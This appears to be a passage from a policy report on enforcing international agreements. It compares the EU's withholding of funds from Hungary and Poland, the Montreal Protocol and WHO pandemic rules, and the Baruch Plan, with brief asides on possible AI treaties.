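The European Parliament sued in March 2024 because it thought the Commission had released the €10.2 billion too easily. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an Advocate General who gives the Court non-binding advice before it rules, recommended that the judges annul the release. In her view, the Commission could not pay until Hungary had met every requirement the Commission had set, with the new laws in force and officials applying them. She found that the Commission had not properly assessed the reforms concerning the supreme court, appointments to the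 constitutional court, and judges' freedom to refer questions to the EU court. She also found that it had failed to explain why it departed from its own requirements.

Hungary changed government before the judges ruled. Péter Magyar's centre-right Tisza party beat Orbán in April 2026 and won enough seats to amend the constitution. In May, the Commission said the new government's reforms would allow it to release €16.4 billion (Komuves and Szakacs, 2026, *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release*). Payments would begin late in the year if the government kept its promises.

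Magyar now had reason to fear the Parliament's lawsuit, since his government would face the consequences if the Court annulled the release. In June he said he would ask Parliament to withdraw the case, or at least seek a pause, so that Hungarians would not lose money over his predecessor's decisions. The register entry in eucrim's *Case C-225/24* lists the application and Ćapeta's opinion, but no judgment. The dispute showed an awkward feature of financial penalties between states, which is that they can take effect after voters have removed the government responsible.

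According to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), the new government quickly amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, strengthened the Integrity Authority and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest. It also moved to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. On 13 October the Council lifted its measures, including the restrictions on universities. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that the Commission found in November that Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for the €10 billion recovery payment, and that officials expected the deduction for the unmet condition to be "minimal".

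### Did Hungary sell its veto?

The Commission released the €10.2 billion on 13 December 2023. The next day, EU leaders met to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine and whether to give it €50 billion in aid. Both decisions needed every government's agreement, and Orbán opposed them. On 12 December his political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation), had suggested that Hungary might lift its veto if the EU unblocked its money, according to dpa.

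At the summit, Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks, then vetoed the aid. He dropped the veto on 1 February 2024, without any further release of funds. Daniel Freund (2026), a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped start the lawsuit, says Parliament suspects the Commission of in effect buying Orbán's consent. The Commission replied that the two decisions were unrelated and that Hungary had done what it promised on the courts.

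Ćapeta found that Parliament had not sufficiently substantiated its claim that the Commission misused its powers. The timing is suspicious, but the Commission had been examining the judicial reforms since the summer and had to decide at some point. If there was a bargain, the EU got only half of what it wanted. However, Ćapeta also found that the Commission paid too early and without explaining why, as one would expect if it had been in a hurry.

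The events of December 2022 are better evidence that Hungary could trade votes for money. Hungary was then blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. On 12 December it dropped both vetoes, and the other governments agreed to reduce the suspension from €7.5 billion to €6.3 billion and to approve Hungary's recovery plan. Without approval by the end of that year, Hungary would have lost 70% of its recovery grants. Hungary had carried out some of its promises, which also gave legal grounds for the smaller suspension, but the governments plainly negotiated all four matters together.

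Such a trade is possible whenever the offending state values the money more than blocking the decision, and the other states value the decision more than enforcing the conditions. It also costs the other states little, because they have already set the money aside. The fund in the ten-state example had nothing to gain by paying a cheat, but the EU needed Hungary's vote on Ukraine, sanctions and taxes, so its governments had reasons to be lenient that had nothing to do with Hungarian courts.

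A veto gives a state less leverage if the other states can act without it. Both times, governments had prepared to finance Ukraine outside the EU budget, which would have been slower and more complicated but would have left Hungary without a veto to bargain with. An international agency for catastrophic risks would have the same weakness if the governments that judged a violation also needed the violator's consent for something else.

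### Did the money change Hungary?

Orbán's government would almost certainly not have created the Integrity Authority or passed the judicial law of 2023 without the pressure. Withholding the money therefore changed some laws, but it had much less effect on how the government used its power. In December 2024 the Commission refused to lift the measures because Hungary had still not met the fairly modest demand to deal with conflicts of interest in the university trusts.

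The government also looked for money elsewhere, and in 2024 it borrowed €1 billion from Chinese banks. That was a small fraction of what the EU was withholding, but a state with richer allies could escape such pressure more easily.

Most of the reforms came after the election, and Magyar had promised many of them anyway, so the money may have affected their speed more than their content. His government took office in May and had until the end of August to meet the recovery fund's milestones, which gave it a good reason to pass laws quickly.

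A stronger claim is that the freeze helped to remove Orbán. Unfreezing the money was one of Magyar's main campaign promises, and the economy had stagnated for three years, as Komuves and Szakacs note. Hungary's €22 billion in cohesion money was about €3 billion a year over seven years, or around 1.6% of GDP in 2023, so losing all of it would have hurt the economy.

However, the loss was smaller and came later. Hungary could claim money from the 2014–2020 budget for spending up to the end of 2023, and by then the Commission had opened access to the €10.2 billion. The freeze therefore probably explains only a modest part of the stagnation. Voters had other reasons to be angry. Inflation rose above 25% in early 2023, the highest rate in the EU, and in 2024 the president resigned after pardoning a man who had helped cover up child abuse. That scandal launched Magyar's political career. *EU restores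 funding to Hungary after anti-corruption reforms* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Hungarians voted in 2026, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called the highest turnout since the end of Communist rule.

The freeze may have mattered most as a campaign issue. Magyar could promise to bring home a specific sum that Orbán had failed to obtain. How many votes this was worth is unknown. The 2022 election is a reason for caution, because Hungarians gave Orbán another two-thirds majority when the EU was already holding up the recovery money, though the largest freezes came later.

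The EU also withheld money from Poland. It made recovery money depend on changes to how Poland disciplined judges, and it withheld cohesion money over fundamental rights. The nationalist Law and Justice government abolished a disputed disciplinary chamber but replaced it with another body and kept much of its influence over the courts. The party lost its majority in October 2023, and Donald Tusk, who had promised to unlock the funds, became prime minister in December.

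Two countries are a small sample, but in both the government gave way on some laws and kept the powers it valued most, and larger changes came only after an election. Withholding money seems to be a weak way to get reforms that would endanger a government's hold on power, because a delayed motorway threatens a government less than an independent prosecutor does.

The EU also used Poland's funds to collect a fine. From late 2021 the Court fined Poland €1 million a day, later halved, for failing to suspend the disciplinary chamber. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted about €320 million from the EU funds it was due to receive. The Commission did the same after the Court fined Hungary in 2024 over its asylum policy.

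### Slow, selective and political

Critics who wanted a tougher EU complained mainly about the delay. The regulation took effect in January 2021, but the Council did not use it until almost two years later, when Orbán had been in power for twelve years. Parliament sued the Commission for failing to act but dropped the case in May 2022, after the Commission had opened the procedure against Hungary, as Hungary Today reported. The 2020 compromise over the budget caused part of the delay.

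The charge of selectivity rests largely on the comparison with Poland. The Commission never used the regulation against Poland, and from 2021 to 2025 the Council imposed measures only on Hungary. Some of this difference has a legal explanation. The Commission's complaint about Poland concerned judges, while in Hungary it could point to irregularities in the spending of EU money.

The release of Poland's money is harder to defend. In February 2024, eleven weeks after Tusk took office, the Commission gave Poland access to as much as €137 billion. Tusk's government had presented a plan to restore judicial independence and had begun to change how it treated judges, but it could not pass the main laws because President Andrzej Duda opposed them. Ćapeta later proposed that Hungary's reforms should be in force and applied before the Commission released its money. Under that standard, the Commission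 might have had to withhold much of Poland's money for longer.

Orbán's supporters saw the whole process as political. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán calls repayment ‘absurd’ as EU court opinion questions EUR 10 billion* reports that Balázs Orbán called Ćapeta's opinion a political message and said Hungary had become a target for departing from the script of the European elite. The European Conservative's *EU Court Says Hungary Funds Were Unlawfully Released in 2023* noted that the opinion came just weeks before the election. But the opinion is poor evidence of a Commission campaign against Orbán, because Advocates General are independent of the Commission and Ćapeta criticised the Commission for being too generous to Hungary.

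The quick agreement with Magyar strengthens the complaint. The Commission announced the €16.4 billion within weeks of his taking office, just as it had moved quickly for Tusk. In Hungary's case, though, the Council waited until October, by which time parliament had passed the anti-corruption laws. The Commission has always said that it judges reforms, not governments. DW's *Hungary* (2024) reported its statement that it had "acted in full compliance with EU law" in the 2023 release.

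Outsiders have had trouble checking this, partly because the Commission did not publish its decision of December 2023. Ćapeta argued that the Commission owed an explanation to EU citizens as well as to Hungary, because it was spending public money. If the Court adopted her reasoning, the Commission would have to show that a country had met each condition before releasing money to it, even if the Commission needed that country's vote or preferred its new government.

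## Two world treaties compared: ozone and pandemics

The EU could withhold money from Hungary because every member pays into a common budget and leaving the Union is expensive. A world treaty starts without those advantages, yet every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of these chemicals. The rules on pandemics, negotiated through the World Health Organization (WHO), also cover nearly the whole world, but a government that ignores them loses very little.

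### How the ozone treaty works

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy ozone no matter which country releases them, so this is a total-effort risk. The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The current text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), required them to stop altogether in 1996, except for uses the members agreed were essential.

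An unusual voting rule made it easier to tighten the limits. Members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on any substance the treaty already covers, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, even those that voted against it, so on this subject the members' meeting acts as a supranational body.

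To control a new substance, members must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed such an amendment in Kigali in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In practice, members have adopted every tighter control by consensus. The voting rule may still have helped, because a government that expects to lose a vote has little to gain by holding out.

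The treaty also restricts trade with countries that stay outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-member can avoid these bans only by proving that it fully complies with the treaty's controls. A country that refuses to accept an amendment's controls on a substance counts as a non-member when it trades in that substance.

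Developing countries received extra time and financial help. Those that used less than 0.3 kg of the main substances per person could delay each limit by ten years, and eventually had until 2010 to give up CFCs. Since 1991, industrial countries have paid into a Multilateral Fund, in proportions based on the UN's scale for dividing its own budget. The fund covers the extra cost of complying, such as the new equipment a factory needs to make refrigerators without CFCs. It therefore resembles the payment to the high-cost state in the ten-state example, while the Cohesion Fund does not.

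Seven developing and seven other countries sit on the fund's Executive Committee. Decisions need two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Executive Committee*, this prevents either donors or recipients from dominating. The committee also attaches conditions to the money, as UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) shows. A country must report what it did with its last instalment for reducing HFCs before it receives the next. The smallest users receive fixed sums of $135,000 to $360,000 and must promise to cut HFC use by at least 10% without asking for more money.

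Donors have obligations too. A developing country can notify the other members that it cannot comply because the promised money or technology did not arrive. The other members may not start proceedings against it for breaking the rules until they have considered the complaint.

From 1991 to 2025, donors pledged $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, of which the fund paid out $3.90 billion, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. It has approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. By May 1997, China, the country with the most factories to convert, had received 26% of about $570 million, according to the American government report *International Environment*. The pledges over 35 years total less than the €6.3 billion that the EU suspended for Hungary in a single decision.

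Donors have recently become less generous. The fund's budget for 2024–2026 was its largest ever, at just under $1 billion, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. An expert panel then estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, about a quarter less than the $475 million in new contributions that IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) gives for 2021–2023. The other $335 million was money the fund had not yet spent, which gave donors a reasonable argument for contributing less. Using it now will leave a smaller reserve for the next budget.

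### When members broke the rules

A committee of ten members reviews the figures that countries report and recommends what to do about violations. A country can also report its own violations. The full meeting of members may offer help, issue a warning, or suspend treaty privileges, including trade with other members and access to the fund.

Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it admitted that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. Its economy had collapsed, and as an industrial country it could not draw on the Multilateral Fund. The other members overrode its objections, restricted its exports of CFCs and made further international aid depend on detailed reporting. The Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in poorer countries, then paid to convert Russian factories, and a group of governments paid the producers to close. Production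 ended in late 2000, almost five years late.

The restrictions worked partly because Russia wanted both the export markets and the aid, but Russia had also admitted its violation. A secret violation is harder to deal with. Members learned of one in 2018, when the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012. Countries had been reporting almost no production of this gas, which factories once used to make insulating foam.

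Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government closed illegal plants and increased inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. Members questioned China about the emissions but did not put it through the formal procedure they had used for Russia.

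Outside measurement succeeded here because sampling the air over Korea does not require China's permission. But it depended on stations downwind of the factories, and large parts of the world have none. Members now face a similar problem with HFC-23, an exceptionally strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in chemical plants. Measured emissions are well above what countries report. In November 2026 members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations. The Multilateral Fund has set aside $9.25 million for three regional pilot projects.

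### Trade bans or cheap substitutes?

Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the treaty succeeded because it changed what countries gained by joining. The trade bans made it costly to stay out, and the payments removed poorer countries' main reason not to join. The bans also prevented factories from moving to non-member countries and selling CFCs from there.

The trade threat grows as more countries join. Suppose that in the ten-state example, each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 1.5. If five states have joined, a sixth would get 2 inside the agreement and 2.5 outside, so it stays out. If six have joined, the next would get 4 inside and 3 outside, so it joins, and the others then have even more reason to follow. Once nine are members, the tenth gets 10 inside and only 4.5 outside. (These figures leave out the trade that members themselves lose, which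 is another reason why a small group would struggle to carry out the threat.)

Reaching that tipping point is difficult, so governments agreed that the Montreal Protocol would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The order in which countries joined also fits Barrett's account. China and India stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to create the fund, then joined in 1991 and 1992. South Korea, which exported many of the products facing import bans, also joined in 1992.

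James Murdoch and Todd Sandler had proposed a different explanation in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997), that the treaty mostly recorded what governments were willing to do anyway. They found that many countries cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s before the treaty required any cuts, and by more than it later required. Richer countries made larger cuts, as one would expect if each government was acting in its own interest.

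For the United States, the costs and benefits make this plausible. In 1988 the government estimated that controlling CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and that it would gain well over $1 trillion even if no other country did the same, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Substitutes were also becoming available. DuPont, the largest producer, announced that year that it would stop making CFCs, and it could expect to earn more from their replacements than smaller competitors would.

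But the treaty helped make the substitutes cheap by guaranteeing that companies would have customers for them. Self-interest also explains the actions of the rich countries in Murdoch and Sandler's data better than those of China and India, where demand for refrigerators was growing fast and CFCs were still the cheapest option. The trade bans and payments that Barrett describes probably mattered most for these later members.

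HFCs will be another test, because the ban on trading them with non-members does not begin until 2033. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption fell in 2024. That suggests countries will do a fair amount without a trade ban in force, though they know one is coming. The early targets are also mild for most developing countries, which until 2028 only have to keep their use from rising.

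### Duties without penalties

The International Health Regulations require countries to maintain the laboratories and staff needed to detect outbreaks. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may threaten other countries. WHO's director-general can then declare an international emergency and recommend measures, which governments are free to ignore.

Members amended the regulations in June 2024. They created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee that helps countries carry out their duties but cannot punish them. Amendments bind every country that does not reject them in time, much like the shipping rules of the International Maritime Organization. The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The United States had rejected them that July, saying they threatened its sovereignty.

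Detecting outbreaks is closer to a weakest-link problem than protecting the ozone layer, because a virus that one country misses can reach all the others. The International Health Regulations give governments little incentive to report what they find. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries closed their borders to travellers from the country within days, against WHO's advice. A government that had not reported the variant would have avoided the damage to its tourism, at least for a while.

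The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, gives countries broader duties. They are to prepare plans to prevent pandemics, monitor diseases that could spread from animals, protect health workers and help manufacturers in poorer countries obtain the technology to make vaccines. Much of this depends on what each country can afford or on terms that both sides accept. WHO describes the agreement as legally binding, but it contains no sanctions, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if the parties consent.

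Negotiators also included a clause denying WHO any authority over national laws and policies, including any power to order a country to impose lockdowns, require vaccination or turn away travellers. They were responding to widespread claims, in the United States and elsewhere, that the agreement would give WHO these powers. The clause probably made the agreement easier to adopt. In committee, no country voted against the agreement, though eleven abstained.

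### Samples in exchange for vaccines

The agreement's most original part is a planned exchange called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that. WHO would distribute them according to need.

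Richer countries want samples of viruses and poorer countries want vaccines, which has sometimes given poorer countries leverage. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with an agreement to exchange flu samples for a share of vaccines. The new system would extend this exchange to other diseases.

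However, the two halves of the bargain happen months apart. A country shares a virus at the start of an outbreak, and anyone with a copy of the sequence can begin work on a vaccine. The doses arrive later, when governments with vaccine factories are under pressure to keep them. During COVID-19, several governments restricted exports of vaccines or the materials to make them. Developing countries therefore want firm contracts before companies use what they share, while countries with large drug industries worry that too many conditions would slow research.

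Governments left the details to an annex, which they must adopt before the agreement can open for signature. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, objected in its *Statement to the Intergovernmental Working Group (IGWG) on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2025) that the first draft of the annex would not achieve its purpose of making access fairer. Governments were supposed to adopt the annex in May 2026, but on 1 May WHO (2026) announced that its members needed more time.

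In September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover, what to require of laboratories and databases, and how an advisory group should report. *WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), an account for the campaign group Third World Network, described a calm atmosphere and some convergence but no consensus. At the start of November, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). After nearly two more weeks of negotiations, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target. Even if member states meet it, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

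Negotiators could not easily have copied the ozone treaty's trade bans. CFCs are products that customs officers can stop, whereas the main duties in a pandemic concern what a government does in its own clinics and laboratories. Cutting off trade after an outbreak would also discourage reporting even more. Vaccines are the obvious benefit to reserve for members, but refusing them to a country would punish its patients and leave the virus circulating where it could infect everyone else. (Some proposals for an AI treaty would reserve access to advanced chips for members, which would not have this particular drawback.)

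Money is a more suitable lever. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays for laboratories, surveillance and training in poorer countries. Like the ozone fund, it gives donor and recipient governments equal numbers of votes on its board. But contributions are voluntary, and its first two rounds of grants totalled about $885 million. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. A country that still cannot detect an outbreak can reasonably say that it did not receive the money to do so.

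### The four powers in both treaties

The table applies the questions about rules, inspection, punishment and exit to the two arrangements.

| Power | Montreal Protocol | Health Regulations and Pandemic Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Two-thirds of members can tighten existing limits for all; new substances require ratification | Amended regulations bind countries that do not reject them; the agreement will bind only those that ratify it |
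| Inspection | Countries report their own data; the committee needs an invitation to visit | Countries report their own outbreaks; WHO can query outside reports but needs consent to visit |
| Punishment | Members can suspend trade privileges and funding | None |
| Exit | Possible after four years, with a year's notice, but the trade bans then apply | Possible from the agreement after two years, with a year's notice and no penalty |

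Neither arrangement includes compulsory inspection, and this matters more for pandemics. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, so scientists can measure it from a mountain in Hawaii. But early evidence of an outbreak is in hospital records and samples that the government controls. The international team that WHO sent to study the origin of COVID-19 reached Wuhan in January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases, and China did not give it all the raw patient data it requested.

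The United States has treated the two bodies differently. It gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, where it was the largest contributor, and left a year later without paying the dues WHO said it owed. But in 2025 it had a seat on the ozone fund's Executive Committee, and EIA reports that it repeatedly called the fund's last budget too high. Leaving the ozone treaty could exclude American chemical companies from much of the world trade in HFCs after 2033, so even a government hostile to international bodies has a reason to stay and argue for a smaller budget.

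## The Baruch Plan of 1946: a world agency without a veto

In 1946 the United States proposed that a world agency own or manage the plants that could produce an atomic bomb, and that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a violator. This was a much stronger arrangement than the later ozone treaty. Scientists can now detect CFC emissions from outside a country, but nobody in 1946 could detect a secret bomb programme that way.

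The United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and was the only country that had any. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to find ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. To prepare the American position, the secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the consultants. Their leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

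### Why the consultants rejected inspection

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail. Most of the steps in making fuel for a power station are also steps in making a bomb. If countries ran their own uranium mines and reactors and only promised not to build weapons, inspectors would have to judge what those countries intended to do with the material.

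Inspection would also take an enormous staff. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion. The inspectors would have to question people as well as read the instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Able engineers would not want such a job, so the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were watching. Their presence would constantly remind the host country that others doubted its good faith. The consultants thought this suspicion could itself drive a government to start secret work.

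### Ownership instead

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, inspectors could treat any other mine as a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They thought the plan feasible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and rich deposits seemed to occur only under special geological conditions.

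An activity counted as dangerous if it helped to solve one of the main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and turning that into a weapon. The Authority would have a monopoly on all dangerous activities, including research on atomic explosives, which it would do so that it could recognise new ways of cheating. Countries and companies could get licences to use radioactive tracers in medicine, operate small research reactors and eventually generate electricity with fuel leased from the Authority. About half of all atomic power would still come from the Authority's own plants, as a by-product of making fuel.

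The Authority would "denature" the leased fuel by mixing in material that made it unsuitable for bombs. A country that seized the fuel from one power reactor might then need two or three years to make a few weapons. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened a group of scientists in April to review how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that denaturing is not technically possible. That is true of plutonium, but uranium that is diluted enough cannot be used in a bomb until somebody enriches it again.

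The Authority could not defend its plants against the countries that hosted them. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would gain no lead over its rivals. International ownership would have made secret programmes easier to spot, but it would also have left more countries close to a bomb if the system collapsed. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN, estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only 12 months if it seized a working plant.

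### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress trusted him. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report, but he kept most of it. He was vaguer than the report about who would own the mines, saying only that the Authority should bring the world's uranium under its "dominion".

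Baruch's main addition was punishment. The consultants had designed a system to warn governments of a violation early enough for them to decide what to do. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. Automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

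Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if its five permanent members agreed, so each of them could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto only for atomic violations. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but privately called this clause "unrealistic". Baruch did not specify the penalties or who would carry them out, and it was hard to think of a penalty short of war that would stop a great power.

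### Who would disarm first?

The American plan would have come into force in stages. The Authority would start by surveying the world's uranium and bringing it under control, then take over the dangerous plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system was working. Acheson's committee deliberately left open the date when production would stop. The consultants reassured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any point.

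Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Within six months, each would pass its own laws to punish violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
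| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| Inspection | Mostly a by-product of ownership and licensing | The same, with guaranteed access | A committee under the Security Council oversees the ban |
| Punishment | Other states decide how to respond | Fixed penalties, with no veto | National courts; the veto remains |
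| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, with no date set | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |

Each government proposed a sequence of steps that put its own sacrifice last. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could learn what they wanted and then abandon the process with little to lose. Gromyko's sequence was no fairer, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had inspected a Soviet plant.

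*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a similar warning about AI from Boudreaux and colleagues, who say that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

### The vote and the end of the talks

At the end of December 1946 the UNAEC approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. Limiting the veto therefore required the consent of every state that held it.

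By early 1947 the plan no longer had any chance of adoption, according to a history from OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy, but the talks continued. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that an international commission regularly inspect mines and plants that governments would continue to own. According to the newspaper report *Atomic Energy*, Britain, Canada, China and France rejected this in the spring of 1948 because they thought it could neither prevent the diversion of material nor detect secret plants.

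In May 1948, the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* announced an impasse. The State Department recorded that on 22 June the Security Council voted 9 to 2 for an American resolution on the commission's work, but the Soviet vote against it counted as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Discussions stopped that November, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972).

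### Why did it fail?

The veto attracted the most attention at the time, and Gromyko insisted on keeping it. But Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought that Baruch's demand to remove it had little practical value. Wallace pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war, without the Security Council's approval. If Baruch had dropped the demand, the two governments would still have disagreed about ownership and about who should disarm first. He had also told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he could hardly compromise.

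There is better evidence that the sequence of steps mattered. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. Redrafting the plan could not easily have solved this problem. A government can destroy its bombs in weeks, but surveying a country as large as the Soviet Union would take years, and American scientists would still know how to build new bombs. A survey thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have given the American air force a list of targets. Moscow had reason to fear this, since several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

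Probably no sequence would have satisfied Stalin, though. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* examines the cables he exchanged with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. In October a Soviet physicist, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, had warned that the delegation seemed to oppose all verification. Molotov then suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin approved.

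Molotov's apparent flexibility was a response to American criticism, and the Wilson Center cautions that the cables do not show that either man wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

Gromyko may have been right about Truman too. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because the country was rapidly demobilising the troops who might have to defend Western Europe. Groves expected the American monopoly to last for many years, partly because he believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The consultants seem to have believed in their plan, but nobody ever tested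 the American promise to disarm. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949.

Espionage is the hardest factor to assess. A Soviet spy ring came to light in early 1946, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, was passing secrets to Moscow. Historians disagree about how much the discovery of spying changed American policy. The spying may have mattered more because it reduced the value of the American offer, since Stalin was already getting some of the same information without making concessions.

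Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran added to the distrust, and distrust is especially damaging when one betrayal could be fatal. In the weakest-link version of the ten-state example, a state needed only slightly better than even odds, because it could lose no more than the 10 it could gain. If it could lose 90, because betrayal would leave a rival as the only country with a bomb, it would have to be more than 90% sure of the others. Neither government was close to that confident in 1946.

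Zaidi and Dafoe judge that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. A better draft could have avoided the dispute over the veto and perhaps improved the sequence of steps. But it could not have changed Stalin's decision to build a bomb, or made Washington feel safe without one.

International ownership was never tried. Skobel'tsyn expected any such authority to be American in practice, which was plausible when the United States and its allies dominated the UN. The Authority would also have run large power stations inside the Soviet planned economy, and the consultants admitted they had no ready answer to how an international agency would sell electricity within a national economy. International ownership still has supporters, some of whom propose joint international laboratories for advanced AI.

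### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower took a much less ambitious approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. By then Britain also had the bomb, and the two superpowers were developing hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. No country had to give up weapons or plants, so there was no argument about who should disarm first. The Soviet government was sceptical, but it joined the negotiations because it did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful use of atomic energy. It then sided with India and other developing countries that opposed strict safeguards. The negotiations led to the founding in 1957 of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes nuclear energy and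 inspects countries under agreements they have accepted. The store of nuclear material never became important, because countries mostly preferred to buy fuel directly from one another.

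## How nuclear inspection works: the IAEA and Euratom

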